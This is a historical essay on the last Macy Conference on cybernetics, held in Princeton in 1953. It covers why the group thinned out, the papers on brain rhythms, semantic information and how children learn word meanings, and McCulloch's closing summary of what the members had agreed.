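# The tenth and last Macy Conference on cybernetics (Princeton, April 1953) and the end of the series

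## The cybernetics group before its last meeting, 1946–1952

The Macy conferences on cybernetics were ten small meetings, held between 1946 and 1953, where mathematicians, engineers, brain scientists, psychiatrists and anthropologists discussed feedback, information and purpose. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the subject in a 1948 book, and the group adopted the word in its title in 1950. The first nine meetings took place in New York and the last in Princeton, New Jersey, in April 1953. By then, some of the people most closely associated with cybernetics had stopped attending.

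The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation of New York, a medical charity, paid for the meetings. Its medical director, Frank Fremont-Smith, sponsored the series, and Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and brain physiologist at the University of Illinois, chaired all ten meetings. In 1943 McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts had published a paper that treated nerve cells as on-off devices and worked out what networks of them could compute.

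The series grew out of an earlier Macy meeting, in 1942, at which the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth presented ideas he had developed with Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Accounts differ on who then persuaded the foundation to hold a series. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, written in 1969, McCulloch names himself and Rosenblueth. Whitaker, in *The Macy Conferences* (2003), chiefly credits McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Wiener and John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer designer, later left the group, and Whitaker denies that either had done much to set up the series.

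Twenty-one regular members and one guest attended the first meeting, in March 1946, according to *The Macy Conferences*, a meeting-by-meeting summary from the American Society for Cybernetics. Regular members belonged to the continuing group, while guests were invited to one or more meetings. Besides the people already named, the regulars included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie, the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop. McCulloch recalled a limit of 25 people, including guests, and a rule that each discipline should have at least two people there, so that every speaker had a listener who knew his jargon. Even so, Whitaker points out that most of the participants came from psychology or the study of the nervous system.

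The foundation wanted conversation, so it planned for one or two presentations a day and encouraged the other participants to interrupt. The programme could be much fuller, and the Society's summary lists ten speakers for the two-day meeting in March 1946. Fremont-Smith opened that first meeting by telling the members that each such group "is an experiment", and that they would meet again if they wanted to. They did, but the meetings were difficult. McCulloch remembered working in shirt sleeves from morning until after supper, with Wiener pleading to be allowed to finish a sentence. Mead broke a tooth during one heated argument and noticed only after the meeting. Some participants left in tears and never returned. McCulloch wrote that "the first five meetings were intolerable" and that nothing the group recorded at them was fit to print.

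The first five meetings therefore have no published proceedings. Starting with the sixth, in 1949, the foundation published a volume of Transactions for each meeting, edited by the physicist Heinz von Foerster with Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. For the early years, historians depend on letters, a retrospective summary by McCulloch and participants' much later recollections. Steve Heims gathered much of this material for *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), but he was more interested in the psychologists and social scientists than in the engineers and mathematicians. The Society's summary draws heavily on Heims and so has some of the same slant.

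### Negative feedback and the turn to information

The group first came together around the idea of negative feedback, which members also called inverse feedback. In negative feedback, a system's output returns to the system and reduces its deviation from some state. A household thermostat is the usual example. It switches the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room has warmed, so the heating's effect on the room controls the heating. The feedback is "negative" because the correction opposes the error. If warmth instead triggered more heating, the temperature would rise until something failed.

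This gave scientists in the 1940s a respectable way to talk about purpose. A heating system behaves as if it were aiming at 20 degrees, but every step in the process is an ordinary cause with an ordinary effect, and no future event has to influence the present. The titles of the second and third meetings therefore included the phrase "teleological mechanisms", meaning mechanisms that pursue ends.

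Doctors in the group also tried to explain disorders as the result of faulty loops. When McCulloch was a hospital resident in the late 1920s, he and a colleague asked whether the tremors of Parkinsonism came from signals circulating repeatedly between the spinal cord and the muscles. Later he hoped that self-sustaining loops inside the brain would explain compulsive behaviour, anxiety and the first stages of memory. Kubie had published a theory of closed circuits in the nervous system in 1930, and at the first Macy meeting he spoke about compulsive repetition in neurosis.

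Kubie spoke there of "energy" in Freud's sense, which set off a long argument. The group was already moving towards a different vocabulary. McCulloch credited Bigelow with the decisive step, which came out of wartime work with Wiener on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A pilot flying to a destination has to know the result of his last movement of the controls. He may learn it from a dial, a voice on the radio or a look out of the window. Neither the physical carrier nor the amount of energy in it matters, provided that the information reaches him. Similarly, in a heating system with a thermostat, the fuel supplies the heat, while the signal that turns on the burner supplies almost none and could be replaced by a shout down the cellar stairs. McCulloch called this "the crucial and the central notion of cybernetics". It explains why a mathematician and an anthropologist thought they might have something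 to discuss, since a description in terms of information can apply whether the parts are valves, nerves or people.

In 1948 Claude Shannon, of Bell Laboratories, defined a measure of information. In his theory the amount of information in a signal depends on how improbable that signal is among all the possible signals. A signal of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so one of two equally likely signals carries one bit, and one of eight equally likely signals carries three. The average over the whole set is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. This formula has the same form and sign as the physicist's formula for entropy, and differs only in a constant factor and the base of the logarithm. Some members of the group later identified information with negative entropy, or negentropy, a quantity that falls as disorder grows. McCulloch also wrote that Shannon's measure resembles negative entropy, but noted that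 it lacks the constant that relates entropy to energy.

Shannon's measure of information does not depend on meaning, so a love letter and a grocery list carry the same amount if they are equally improbable. Shannon came as a guest in 1950 to speak about redundancy in printed English. Leaving out meaning suited the engineers, but not everyone. At the eighth meeting, in 1951, the British physicist Donald MacKay presented an account of information in which he tried to include meaning, and the members argued over whether it belonged in the concept. They had not settled the question by the last meeting.

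### The thinning of the group

The group met five times in its first two years, in March and October of both 1946 and 1947 and in the spring of 1948. From 1949 it met once a year. The annual meetings were calmer, and McCulloch thought that by then the members had learned to address any scientist as a layman on subjects outside his own field.

The group had also begun to lose people. The psychologist Kurt Lewin died shortly before the third meeting. The psychologist Molly Harrower threatened to resign after the group gave Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, a rough reception in October 1947. Her colleagues persuaded her to stay, but she had left by 1949. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld stopped attending at about the same time. Some newcomers did not stay. Von Neumann had lobbied for a geneticist, and the group brought in Max Delbrück in 1948 as a possible member. Delbrück told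 Heims in the 1960s that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane", though his judgement may have grown harsher over the years.

Von Neumann missed the sixth meeting, in 1949, but sent a message saying he had calculated that the brain has too few nerve cells to account for what people can do. The members debated this until Pitts showed that the calculation was wrong. The message suggests that von Neumann was still interested in the subject after he had lost interest in the meetings. McCulloch remembered long private sessions with him on how to build reliable computers out of unreliable parts, and in 1948 von Neumann spoke at another gathering, the Hixon Symposium, about machines that reproduce themselves.

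According to the American Society for Cybernetics, neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended the eighth meeting, on 15–16 March 1951, or any later one. Whitaker reports the same, but he compiled the Society's history pages, so his report is not independent confirmation. The Society warns that its list of absences among the regulars includes only those that earlier authors mentioned. Bateson also missed the 1951 meeting. In 1952 the absentees included Northrop and the statistician Leonard Savage, and nine guests came, more than at any other meeting. Fremont-Smith had planned for no more than five.

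McCulloch opened the ninth meeting, in March 1952, by complaining that the series was losing its coherence. Schedule conflicts had kept a number of regulars away, and some members' projects had become secret. He named those of von Neumann and of Alex Bavelas, a psychologist who studied communication in small groups. These members could no longer present the work most relevant to the group's subject, which was a serious problem for meetings that depended on discussing unfinished work. The Society's summary connects the complaint with the political atmosphere of the McCarthy years, but that is an interpretation, and the complaint itself was narrower and more practical.

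Secrecy may help explain von Neumann's absence, but it is a poor explanation for Wiener's. In January 1947 Wiener had announced in *The Atlantic Monthly* that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and from then on he avoided government and industrial work altogether.

### Two warnings from inside

Some of the sharpest criticism of the enterprise came from people who kept attending. At the seventh meeting, in 1950, Gerard objected to inflated claims for cybernetics and to the publicity that the recent conferences had attracted. *Time* and other magazines were presenting the group as pioneers of a fusion of man and machine. Gerard said it had been reasonable for the members to throw out ideas freely and uncritically at first, but they had since grown overconfident about them. He warned especially against relying on mathematical models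 that no observation or experiment could check. He had argued since 1946 that the brain works more by continuous quantities than by on-off signals, so the models of McCulloch and Pitts were an obvious target for him, but his warning does not depend on that dispute.

Two years later Bigelow told the social scientists that they were falling into a trap by surrendering to a fascination with mathematics. His warning carried some weight because he had helped to start the subject and was chief engineer of the computer that von Neumann was building in Princeton. He worried that people who could not judge the mathematics were accepting its results without seeing how little those results covered. Wiener had taken a similar position in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, where he declined to extend his methods to society, although Mead and Bateson had hoped he would. McCulloch later explained that the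 mathematical tools need long runs of uncorrupted data, which are rarely available for societies.

Both warnings are known through the Society's summary and the histories it draws on. If the summary describes them accurately, members doubted the scope of their ideas well before the series ended.

### Wiener's break with McCulloch

The best-known explanation for the group's decline is Wiener's break with McCulloch. In 1951 Wiener cut off all relations with him and the younger men around him, among them Pitts and the physiologist Jerome Lettvin. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman made the episode the centre of their 2005 biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*. As Brown (2006) summarises their case in a review of the book, Wiener's wife Margaret detested McCulloch's drinking and free way of living, and told her husband that several of the young men had taken advantage of their daughter Barbara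 some years before. Wiener believed her and broke with the whole circle. Conway and Siegelman believe the break doomed cybernetics as a unified field.

The evidence for the break is much better than the evidence for its cause. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who reviewed the biography for The New York Review of Books in 2005, says that the accusation had no basis in fact and that Wiener never tried to verify it. Instead, Wiener wrote an angry letter to the president of MIT breaking off the connection. Dyson also notes that the account of Margaret Wiener's role comes from one informant, Rosenblueth, who told Lettvin and others about it ten years after the event. A niece of the Wieners, Hope Franklin O'Neill, protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the biographers had never contacted her, and that the scheming woman in their book was not the aunt she had known.

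The date of the quarrel matters more to the history of the meetings than the motive. Both reviewers give the year as 1951 without a month, which leaves open whether the quarrel came before or after the March meeting that Wiener missed. But Dyson also mentions that Wiener was fifty-seven. Wiener turned fifty-seven on 26 November 1951, so the break would belong to the last five weeks of that year. Dyson may have merely subtracted Wiener's birth year, 1894, from 1951, but the other ages he gives make that unlikely. He has Wiener at fifty-two in January 1947 and at sixty-nine when he died in 1964, and subtraction would give fifty-three and seventy. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, reproduce a photograph of Wiener and McCulloch together at a congress in Paris in 1951. Without a month, it shows only that the two were still meeting at some point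 that year.

So the quarrel probably came about eight months after Wiener's first reported absence. If so, it cannot have caused that absence, but it may well have kept him away in 1952 and 1953, when McCulloch was chairing the meetings. McCulloch is the only participant to have explained the earlier absence. He said that Wiener "rarely had time" for the meetings after *Cybernetics* was published, though Wiener did attend in 1949, after the book had come out. By 1951 Wiener was a public figure who had published a second popular book, and he may just have been busy.

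McCulloch gave no hint of a quarrel in 1953. To explain Wiener's absence, he said that the man who had named cybernetics was "happily immersed" in relativity. Dyson believes that McCulloch never learned why Wiener had dropped him, so there may have been little else he could say in public. The remark may also have been true. The French mathematician Robert Vallée met Wiener in Paris in 1951 and 1953 and in New England in 1954. In *Norbert Wiener in the Early 1950s*, Vallée (1994) remembered him working on hidden variables in quantum mechanics, a different problem from relativity but equally far from the Macy group's work.

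## What was presented at Princeton, 22–24 April 1953

The last conference ran for three days, a day longer than the annual meetings in New York. A captioned group photograph survives. The regular members in it include McCulloch, Mead, Bateson, Kubie, Pitts, Bigelow, Teuber and von Foerster, as well as Northrop and Savage, who had both missed the 1952 meeting. It also shows all eight guests listed by the American Society for Cybernetics, including Shannon, who was at his third Macy meeting. Wiener and von Neumann are missing. The photograph alone doesn't prove that they missed the whole conference, but it is consistent with the Society's account that both had stopped coming.

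Von Neumann's absence is a little odd, because he worked in Princeton, at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to the Society, this was the only one of the ten meetings held outside the Beekman Hotel in New York, and the foundation "supposedly" moved it for his convenience. The Society gives no source for the story. The foundation had stated a general preference for small inns outside large cities, which would also explain the move.

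The foundation's other conferences also suggest a general policy of moving meetings to Princeton. The *Problems of consciousness* series held its second meeting in New York in March 1950 (Abramson, 1951) and its fourth in Princeton on 29–31 March 1953 (Abramson, 1954), about three weeks before the cybernetics group met there. The *Adrenal cortex* series was still meeting in New York in November 1952 (Ralli, 1953) but met in Princeton in November 1953 (Ralli, 1954). The foundation is unlikely to have moved specialists on the adrenal cortex to suit von Neumann. It may still have thought that he would look in on the cybernetics meeting, but the move doesn't need that explanation.

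The published volume contains three papers, all by guests, and two short texts by McCulloch. It has no transcript of the discussion, which Teuber thought too thin to print. The previous year's volume had ten papers, according to the contents list in Pias (2016), *Cybernetics*, an edition of the surviving Transactions. The three guests were a brain physiologist, a logician and a linguist. All three dealt in some way with how a signal comes to stand for something, the question MacKay had left with the group in 1951.

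### Brain rhythms and learning

William Grey Walter, a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, England, was already known for his "tortoises", small wheeled robots that steered towards a light. His *Studies on Activity of the Brain* covered living brains and a machine for observing them.

Electrodes on the scalp pick up small, rhythmic changes in voltage. Pens usually recorded these on moving paper, drawing one wavy line for each pair of electrodes. With many lines, it was very hard to see how activity in one place related to activity in another. Grey Walter's group replaced the pens with a display of 22 cathode-ray tubes, the kind used in early televisions, so that an observer could watch many regions of the head at once. The subject's own brain rhythms drove the display, which worked rather like a stroboscope on a spinning wheel. Activity in time with the rhythm made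 a steady pattern on the tubes, while other activity drifted or blurred.

With this equipment he could follow what happened to a signal after it entered the brain. He described how a signal pattern splits in time, so that one part separates from the rest, and called this "abscission", the botanical term for the shedding of leaves. He also reported that the brain's response to a new stimulus fades as the stimulus is repeated. A flash of light that produces a widespread response at first may produce much less after many repetitions.

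Grey Walter then offered a model of learning in which the brain links two streams of signals, such as those from a bell and from food, when they coincide more often than they would by chance. If the bell and the food each occur independently in one moment out of ten, they should coincide about ten times in a thousand moments. An animal that encounters fifty coincidences in that time has good reason to treat the bell as a sign of food.

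The rule is sensible but hard for a nervous system to apply. The brain has to track how often each event happens alone as well as how often the two coincide, since two very common events will often coincide without being related. A useful sign also usually comes before the thing it predicts, so the brain must hold some trace of the bell until the food arrives. Joining two streams after only one or two coincidences will create many false connections, but an animal that waits for fifty may starve before it learns.

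His display could show where and when activity appeared, and that the response to a repeated stimulus faded. The fading suggests that the brain keeps some record of what has already happened. It does not show that the brain joins two streams of signals, as the model proposes, because a brain could respond less to a repeated flash without ever connecting the flash to anything else. The fading may not even reflect memory, since tired cells would also respond less. The usual check is to change the stimulus slightly. If the response returns at full strength, tiredness is a poor explanation.

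Grey Walter had also built an electronic circuit that learned to connect two signals, which was better evidence than a diagram would have been. It proved that a fairly simple device can learn in roughly this way, though not that brains do. Gerard had warned the group in 1950 about models that no observation could check, but this one could be tested by keeping the number of pairings the same and changing only how often the second event happened without the first. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rescorla did such an experiment with rats, which did not come to fear a tone if electric shocks were just as likely without it. This is good evidence that animals respond to more than the number of coincidences, but it leaves open what the rhythms on the 22 tubes had to do with it.

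### Measuring semantic information

Shannon's measure of information leaves out meaning entirely. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician then working at MIT, presented a way to measure part of what it omits. He had developed the method with Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who had been a leading member of the Vienna Circle. They measured a statement's content, which they called semantic information, by the possible states of the world that the statement rules out.

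Their method needs a small artificial language. One such language describes three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of whom is male or female and young or old. Each individual can be in any of four conditions, so the three together have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states. A complete description picks out exactly one of them. The statement "*a* is male" is compatible with 32 states and rules out the other 32.

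Next, each state receives a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The logical probability of a statement *i*, written *m*(*i*), is the total weight of the states in which it is true. Bar-Hillel gave two measures based on it:

cont(*i*) = 1 − *m*(*i*)

inf(*i*) = −log₂ *m*(*i*)

The first, short for "content", is the weight of the states that the statement rules out. The second has the same form as Shannon's measure for a single signal, but uses logical probability instead of the signal's probability. If all 64 states have equal weight, the measures have the following values.

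| Statement | States left open | *m* | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is male | 32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| *a* is male and *b* is young | 16 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 bits |
| *a* is male or *b* is young | 48 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.42 bits |
| *a* is male or female | 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

"*b* is young" has the same values as "*a* is male", a cont of 1/2 and an inf of 1 bit. Inf is additive for independent statements like these, so together they have an inf of 2 bits. Their joint cont is 3/4 and not 1, because both statements rule out the 16 states in which *a* is female and *b* is old, and cont counts those states only once.

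Cont adds under a different condition, when two statements rule out no state in common. "*a* is male or *b* is young" rules out 16 states, and "*a* is male or *b* is old" rules out a different 16. Together they are equivalent to "*a* is male", and their contents, 1/4 each, add up to its content of 1/2. Their inf values add up to only 0.83 bits, less than the 1 bit for "*a* is male".

The last line of the table shows a limit of both measures. Every logical truth scores zero, however hard it is to prove, because it is true in every possible state. The measures therefore suit an ideal reasoner who sees at once everything that follows from what he knows. A contradiction rules out all 64 states, so its content is 1 and its inf is infinite. Neither measure depends on whether a statement is true, so a false statement can carry as much semantic information as a true one.

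The numbers also depend on the weights. With equal weights, learning that *a* is male gives no reason to expect that *b* is male. Even if the first 999 of a thousand individuals turned out to be male, there would be no reason to expect that the last one is. In his work on induction, Carnap favoured weights that allow learning from experience. If we consider only sex and give equal weight to the four possible numbers of males among the three individuals (none, one, two or three), "*a* is male" still has a probability of 1/2, but the probability of "*a* and *b* are both male" rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The second statement then carries 1.58 bits instead of 2, because learning that *a* is male makes it less surprising that *b* is too. Semantic information is an exact quantity only after someone has chosen both a language and a set of weights.

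### The reward puzzle

Bar-Hillel used a puzzle to show why he wanted two measures. The police have four equally likely suspects in a murder. Three informants come forward one after another, and each clears a different suspect, leaving only one. How should the police divide the reward if they want to pay each informant for the amount of information he supplied?

The answer requires relative measures, which give the amount a new statement adds to what the police already know. This amount is the value of all the statements together minus the value of the earlier ones.

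| Informant | Suspects before | Suspects after | Relative cont | Relative inf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.42 bits |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.58 bits |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 bit |

Relative cont gives the informants equal shares, since each removed one of the four original possibilities. Relative inf gives the third informant as much as the other two together. The first informant removed a quarter of the list, which is worth −log₂ (3/4) bits, the second removed a third of what remained, and the last removed half of what was left after that. For a $600 reward, relative cont would give each informant $200, while relative inf would give them about $125, $175 and $300.

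There is a case for both answers. The case for cont is that the informants did the same kind of work, and the third had the decisive piece only because two others had spoken before him. If they had arrived in the opposite order, the same three pieces of testimony would have earned different sums. With a thousand suspects, however, clearing the first would hardly help the police, whereas clearing one of the last two would solve the case. Relative cont values both at 1/1000. Relative inf gives about 0.0014 bits to the first and 1 bit to the last, which is much closer to what the police would feel they had learned.

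The puzzle has no single right answer because "amount of information" has more than one ordinary sense. It can mean how many possibilities a statement removes or how far the statement reduces the uncertainty that remains. It is a mistake to pick one measure and assume that it must settle every question that uses the word "information".

### Why entropy is a different quantity

Some members of the group made an assumption of that kind about physics when they identified information with negentropy. Bar-Hillel argued against carrying this over to semantic information, since different quantities can share a formula. Entropy is a property of a physical system, such as a gas in a container, and finding its value is a task for physics. The semantic information in a statement depends on a language and on the weights given to its possible states. Once those are fixed, the amount can be calculated,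 and no experiment could prove the result wrong.

For example, "*a* is male" carries 1 bit in the small language above. Writing it in ink, carving it in stone and shouting it across a field have very different physical effects, but the statement rules out the same 32 states each time. Heating the paper raises the paper's entropy, but the statement still carries 1 bit.

Physicists had a better argument for connecting information with entropy than the similarity of their formulas. In 1929 Leo Szilard had studied an imaginary being that observes single molecules and uses what it learns to extract work from heat. He argued that the being must produce at least as much entropy as it saves, or it would break the second law of thermodynamics. If so, making and using a record produces entropy, and the amount is the same whether the record concerns a molecule, a murder suspect or the age of *b*. So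 even if Szilard was right, it doesn't follow that the meaning of a statement is a physical quantity.

Bar-Hillel's measures also differ from Shannon's, even though inf looks similar. Suppose a telegraph office sends the message "*a* is male" 99 times out of 100. In Shannon's sense that message carries only about 0.014 bits, because the recipient expects it, but its semantic information is still 1 bit. Engineers designing a cable need the first number, but it would be strange to use it to judge how much information about *a* the message contains. On this point Bar-Hillel gave the group a clearer answer than it had reached in 1951. Meaning could have its own measure, so it did not have to be part of Shannon's. However, the new measure worked only for very simple languages, not for the conversations and neuroses that interested the psychiatrists in the room.

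### How children learn meanings

Bar-Hillel's calculations begin with a language whose words already have fixed meanings. Yuen Ren Chao, a Chinese-American linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how words first get their meanings for a speaker.

Chao argued that adults pointing at things and naming them isn't enough to teach a child what words mean. If a mother points at a brown dog and says "dog", the child can't tell from the gesture alone whether the word means this one animal, all dogs, anything with four legs, the colour or the act of barking. Pointing at the same dog again doesn't help, because all of those guesses still fit.

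Repeated correction helps the child learn the word. He might be told no when he tries it on a cat, then meet with more approval when he tries it on a black dog. Over many trials, his use of the word comes closer to that of the people around him. In Bar-Hillel's terms, each correction rules out some of the remaining possibilities, much as each informant cleared a suspect. But the child isn't given a list of possible meanings. He has to come up with them himself, and nobody can calculate how many bits of information a correction provides without knowing which ones he has thought of.

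The process also fits the idea the group had started with, negative feedback. The child says a word, other people respond, and their response reduces the difference between his usage and theirs. The community's usage serves as the standard, like the temperature set on a thermostat, except that the child has to infer it from the corrections. These don't have to be explicit. A child who asks for milk with the wrong word and gets juice has learned something, even if no adult meant to teach him.

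Chao also discussed the resistance of linguistic forms to change. Learning by correction would help to produce this resistance. A speaker who decides to use "dog" for cats will be misunderstood until he gives up, so the same pressure that helps a child learn the word also keeps adults using it. Languages do change over time, but one person can do little to change them deliberately.

His most memorable example was a story he had written in Chinese using a single syllable, *shih*, repeated 106 times. It tells of a poet named Shih who likes lions and resolves to eat ten of them. The story makes sense on paper because the words have different characters, but it is nearly unintelligible when read aloud in modern Mandarin, because listeners have only changes of tone to tell the words apart.

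Chao's story can be understood in print but hardly at all when spoken. Mandarin has four main tones, so each syllable of the story can give the listener at most 2 bits in Shannon's sense, too little to pick out the right word from so many. The written characters supply the rest. Many of these words once sounded different, but centuries of change in pronunciation have made them alike while their written forms have stayed distinct, so the story also shows how unevenly a language resists change. This example would have suited a discussion with Shannon, who had told the group in 1950 how much of printed English a reader can predict from what comes before.

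### Traces of the lost discussion

Chao's paper also records a little of what other people said. He refers to a whiskey advertisement that Bateson had brought up and to McCulloch's example of a pilot being "talked in" to land.

The second is easier to interpret. When a pilot can't see the runway, a controller on the ground can follow the aircraft on radar and tell him by radio that he is too high or too far to the left. The pilot adjusts, the controller sees the result, and the next instruction depends on it. This is similar to Bigelow's example of a pilot, except that the feedback now comes through spoken language. An adult correcting a child works in much the same way, although the pilot, unlike the child, has to understand the words before the loop can work.

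The role of the whiskey advertisement is harder to explain. Bateson had spoken in 1952 about humour and paradox in communication, and he was interested in messages that convey something different from their literal content. An advertisement would be an obvious example. It may convey very little about the whiskey and much about the sort of person who drinks it, and counting the states its sentences rule out would miss most of that. It is a guess that Bateson made this point at Princeton, or that he directed it against Bar-Hillel.

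These references show that participants responded to the papers and that Chao included some of their responses in his text. The American Society for Cybernetics describes the discussion as unusually animated, but unfortunately little of it survives. Shannon was at the conference when Bar-Hillel explained what Shannon's theory of information left out, but the volume doesn't record any reply from him.

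## The group's verdict on itself and the foundation's reasons for stopping

McCulloch's two short texts in the Princeton volume are the closest the group came to a verdict on its own work. They are his opening remarks and a review of the first nine meetings that he circulated before the members arrived. The review, *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, starts from Einstein's view of truth as an agreement that allows for the differences between observers. Einstein's observers differed only in position and motion, but the Macy members differed in training, methods and prejudices, and had to reach each other through "a babel of laboratory slangs and technical jargons".

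### What McCulloch thought the group had agreed

His first point was that negative feedback explains regulation and goal-seeking. The members had applied the idea to steam engines, ships' steering gear, reflexes and the cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps control movement. Wiener had compared the cerebellum with the controls of a gun turret. A heavy turret keeps swinging after its motor cuts out, so the controls must calculate in advance when to start braking, as the cerebellum must when an arm reaches for a cup.

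The group had also learned how feedback fails. Signals take time to travel, and a late correction can push in the wrong direction. If each swing of a system returns at half strength, just in time to reinforce the next, a deviation of 10 units falls to 5, then 2.5, and dies away. If it returns at 1.2 times its strength, the deviation grows to 12, then 14.4, until something limits it. Rosenblueth, Pitts and Wiener had analysed a medical case of this, clonus, in which an overactive stretch reflex makes a muscle contract again and again. McCulloch added that loops that are stable alone may be unstable when connected.

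Some of the psychology was equally specific. An animal approaching food keeps it near the centre of its view and can correct each movement by the result. An animal running away can't learn this way, and its behaviour easily becomes stereotyped. The social examples were looser and included kinship rules, hazing, market fluctuations, arms races and the banter that leads to fights "in roosters and boys". McCulloch admitted that at one conference the members grew so tired of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to try to drop the subject until the end of the meeting.

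The second point was that information, not energy, is the crucial variable in feedback, as Bigelow's pilot had shown. Speech was a newer example. McCulloch estimated that speech probably conveys no more than ten bits of information a second, although producing a sound indistinguishable from speech takes about a thousand. Listeners can still follow speech when loud noise replaces half of every tenth of a second.

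McCulloch's third point was that networks of nerve cells can be treated as computing machines. The group's model was the universal machine of the British mathematician Alan Turing, an imaginary device that can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions. McCulloch wrote that such machines could answer any question that was unambiguous and not paradoxical. This claim is too strong unless "paradoxical" is read very broadly, because Turing had proved in 1936 that no machine can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop.

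The comparison with computers also encouraged the members to estimate the size of human memory. John Stroud, a psychologist who had been a guest in 1949 and 1950, imagined memory as a series of snapshots, ten a second, each holding perhaps a thousand bits. Over seventy years that comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bits. Von Foerster had based his estimate on how quickly memories fade and how fast the brain can reach them. McCulloch reported that the two men roughly agreed on a figure between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the range spans a factor of a hundred and the thousand bits per snapshot was only illustrative.

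### Preferences that go in a circle

The psychiatrists had hoped for a common measure of human desires, like price in a market. Kubie suggested starting from urgency, with the needs for air and a moderate temperature at one end and sex at the other. McCulloch replied that a nervous system of only six neurons could have preferences that fit no scale.

A hypothetical animal has three drives, A, B and C, each with its own feedback loop of two neurons. The loops can also inhibit each other. When A and B are both active, A's loop shuts off B's, so the animal pursues A. In the same way, B's loop shuts off C's. If A's loop also shut off C's, the animal would have an ordinary ranking. But if C's loop shut off A's instead, the animal would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

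No set of values can describe these preferences. A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which would make A worth more than itself. Yet the animal always makes the same choice when it meets the same pair. A trader could exploit it by offering B for its C, then A for its B, then C for its A. The animal would welcome every exchange but end up where it started, and poorer if it paid a little each time.

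McCulloch said that such circles would arise half the time if the wiring were left to chance. This is correct if the animal already prefers A to B and B to C, because the third preference can go either way. If all three are random, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements, of which two are circles, so the chance is a quarter.

The example proves that a very simple mechanism can produce circular preferences, but it doesn't show that real animals have them. The members had considered pecking orders, in which one hen may dominate a second, the second a third, and the third the first, but they didn't have enough data on how often this happens.

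The example also doesn't settle an argument that McCulloch had been having with Savage. In 1951 Savage had presented a theory of decisions based on a single measure of value, called utility. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, McCulloch objected that real decisions rarely reduce to one such measure. The six-neuron example supports McCulloch if the theory is meant to describe how creatures behave. If the theory is meant to say how a sensible person should choose, the example is a good argument for Savage, because the animal keeps giving something up to get back to C.

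### How much agreement there really was

McCulloch wrote that the consensus had "never been unanimous" and that the members knew they were guilty of gross ignorance and theoretical incompetence. Their "most notable agreement" was that they had come to know one another a little better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". This was a real, though not scientific, achievement for meetings that had once reduced people to tears.

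McCulloch also told the members that they might find more consensus in his summary than in the Transactions. As chairman he had deliberately called on whoever disagreed, so those who understood and agreed went unrecorded. The point is reasonable, but readers must rely on his impression of what the silent majority thought, which he formed partly by watching their faces. Mead remembered his chairing less kindly, saying in a 1976 interview quoted in Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that he had brought people to the conference and then kept them from talking.

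At least one of the supposed agreements was largely McCulloch's own position. He wrote that the group considered on-off action the only way nerve cells could normally handle so much information, but Gerard had been disputing this since the first meeting. The summary's emphasis is less suspect, because the meetings had often followed McCulloch's interests. The American Society for Cybernetics reproduces a count by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who treated each presentation and the debate it provoked as one unit. Of about 54 units, he assigned 17 to the idea of a logic machine as a model for both brain and computer, which he associated with McCulloch. Human and social communication came next with 11, and information theory had four. Another historian might divide the material differently.

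McCulloch ended the summary by hoping that the members would agree, by the end of the Princeton meeting, to use the terms "quantity of information" and "negentropy" very sparingly. Yet earlier in the same text he had himself written of "the storage of information as negative entropy", and had attributed the view that information is negative entropy to both Wiener and Shannon. He had also noted that one of MacKay's units of information did not behave like Shannon's. Doubling the number of MacKay's "metrons" quadrupled the entropy required, whereas doubling the amount of information in Shannon's sense would only have doubled it. So the members were already using one name for different quantities before Bar-Hillel came to Princeton and argued for separating semantic information from entropy. Without a record of the discussion, it is impossible to know whether they agreed to McCulloch's request.

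### A theory that could be wrong

In his opening remarks McCulloch turned to a theory with which he and Pitts had tried to explain how a brain recognises a shape at any size, or a chord at any pitch. C–E–G and D–F♯–A have no notes in common, yet a listener hears them as the same kind of chord. The brain could shift a chord through all twelve pitches, apply the same test at each one, and average the results. Both chords pass through the same twelve positions in a different order, so they give the same average. A minor chord passes through a different set and can give a different average. Alternatively, the brain could move the input to a standard position before examining it, as the eyes do when they turn to centre an object.

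The arithmetic works, but a brain might do something else. McCulloch told the meeting that others had made strong arguments against the theory, and he conceded that it was probably wrong. He thought it a merit that the theory was definite enough to refute, which partly answered Gerard's warning about untestable models. In the summary, McCulloch still listed the need for circuits of this general kind among the things that had become clear to the group. That is compatible with his concession, since a brain may need some way to ignore changes of size and pitch even if he and Pitts had proposed the wrong one.

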